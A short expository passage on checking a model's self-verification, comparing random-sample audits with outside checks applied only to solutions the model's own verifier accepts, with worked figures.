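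Adding a check of a random sample against known answers takes fewer resources, but it corrects few errors directly. In the same simulation, auditing 40% of the answers and training on the results lowered the error rate only from 25% to 22%. But even a small audit lets the developer estimate how many errors the verifier misses, which can't be done from the verifier's verdicts alone.

A developer can reduce the number of solutions an outside check must examine by applying it only to those the model has already accepted. If a solver is right 30% of the time and the model's own verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, the outside check examines 55 of every 100 solutions. The 45 that the verifier rejects include three correct solutions, which are lost.
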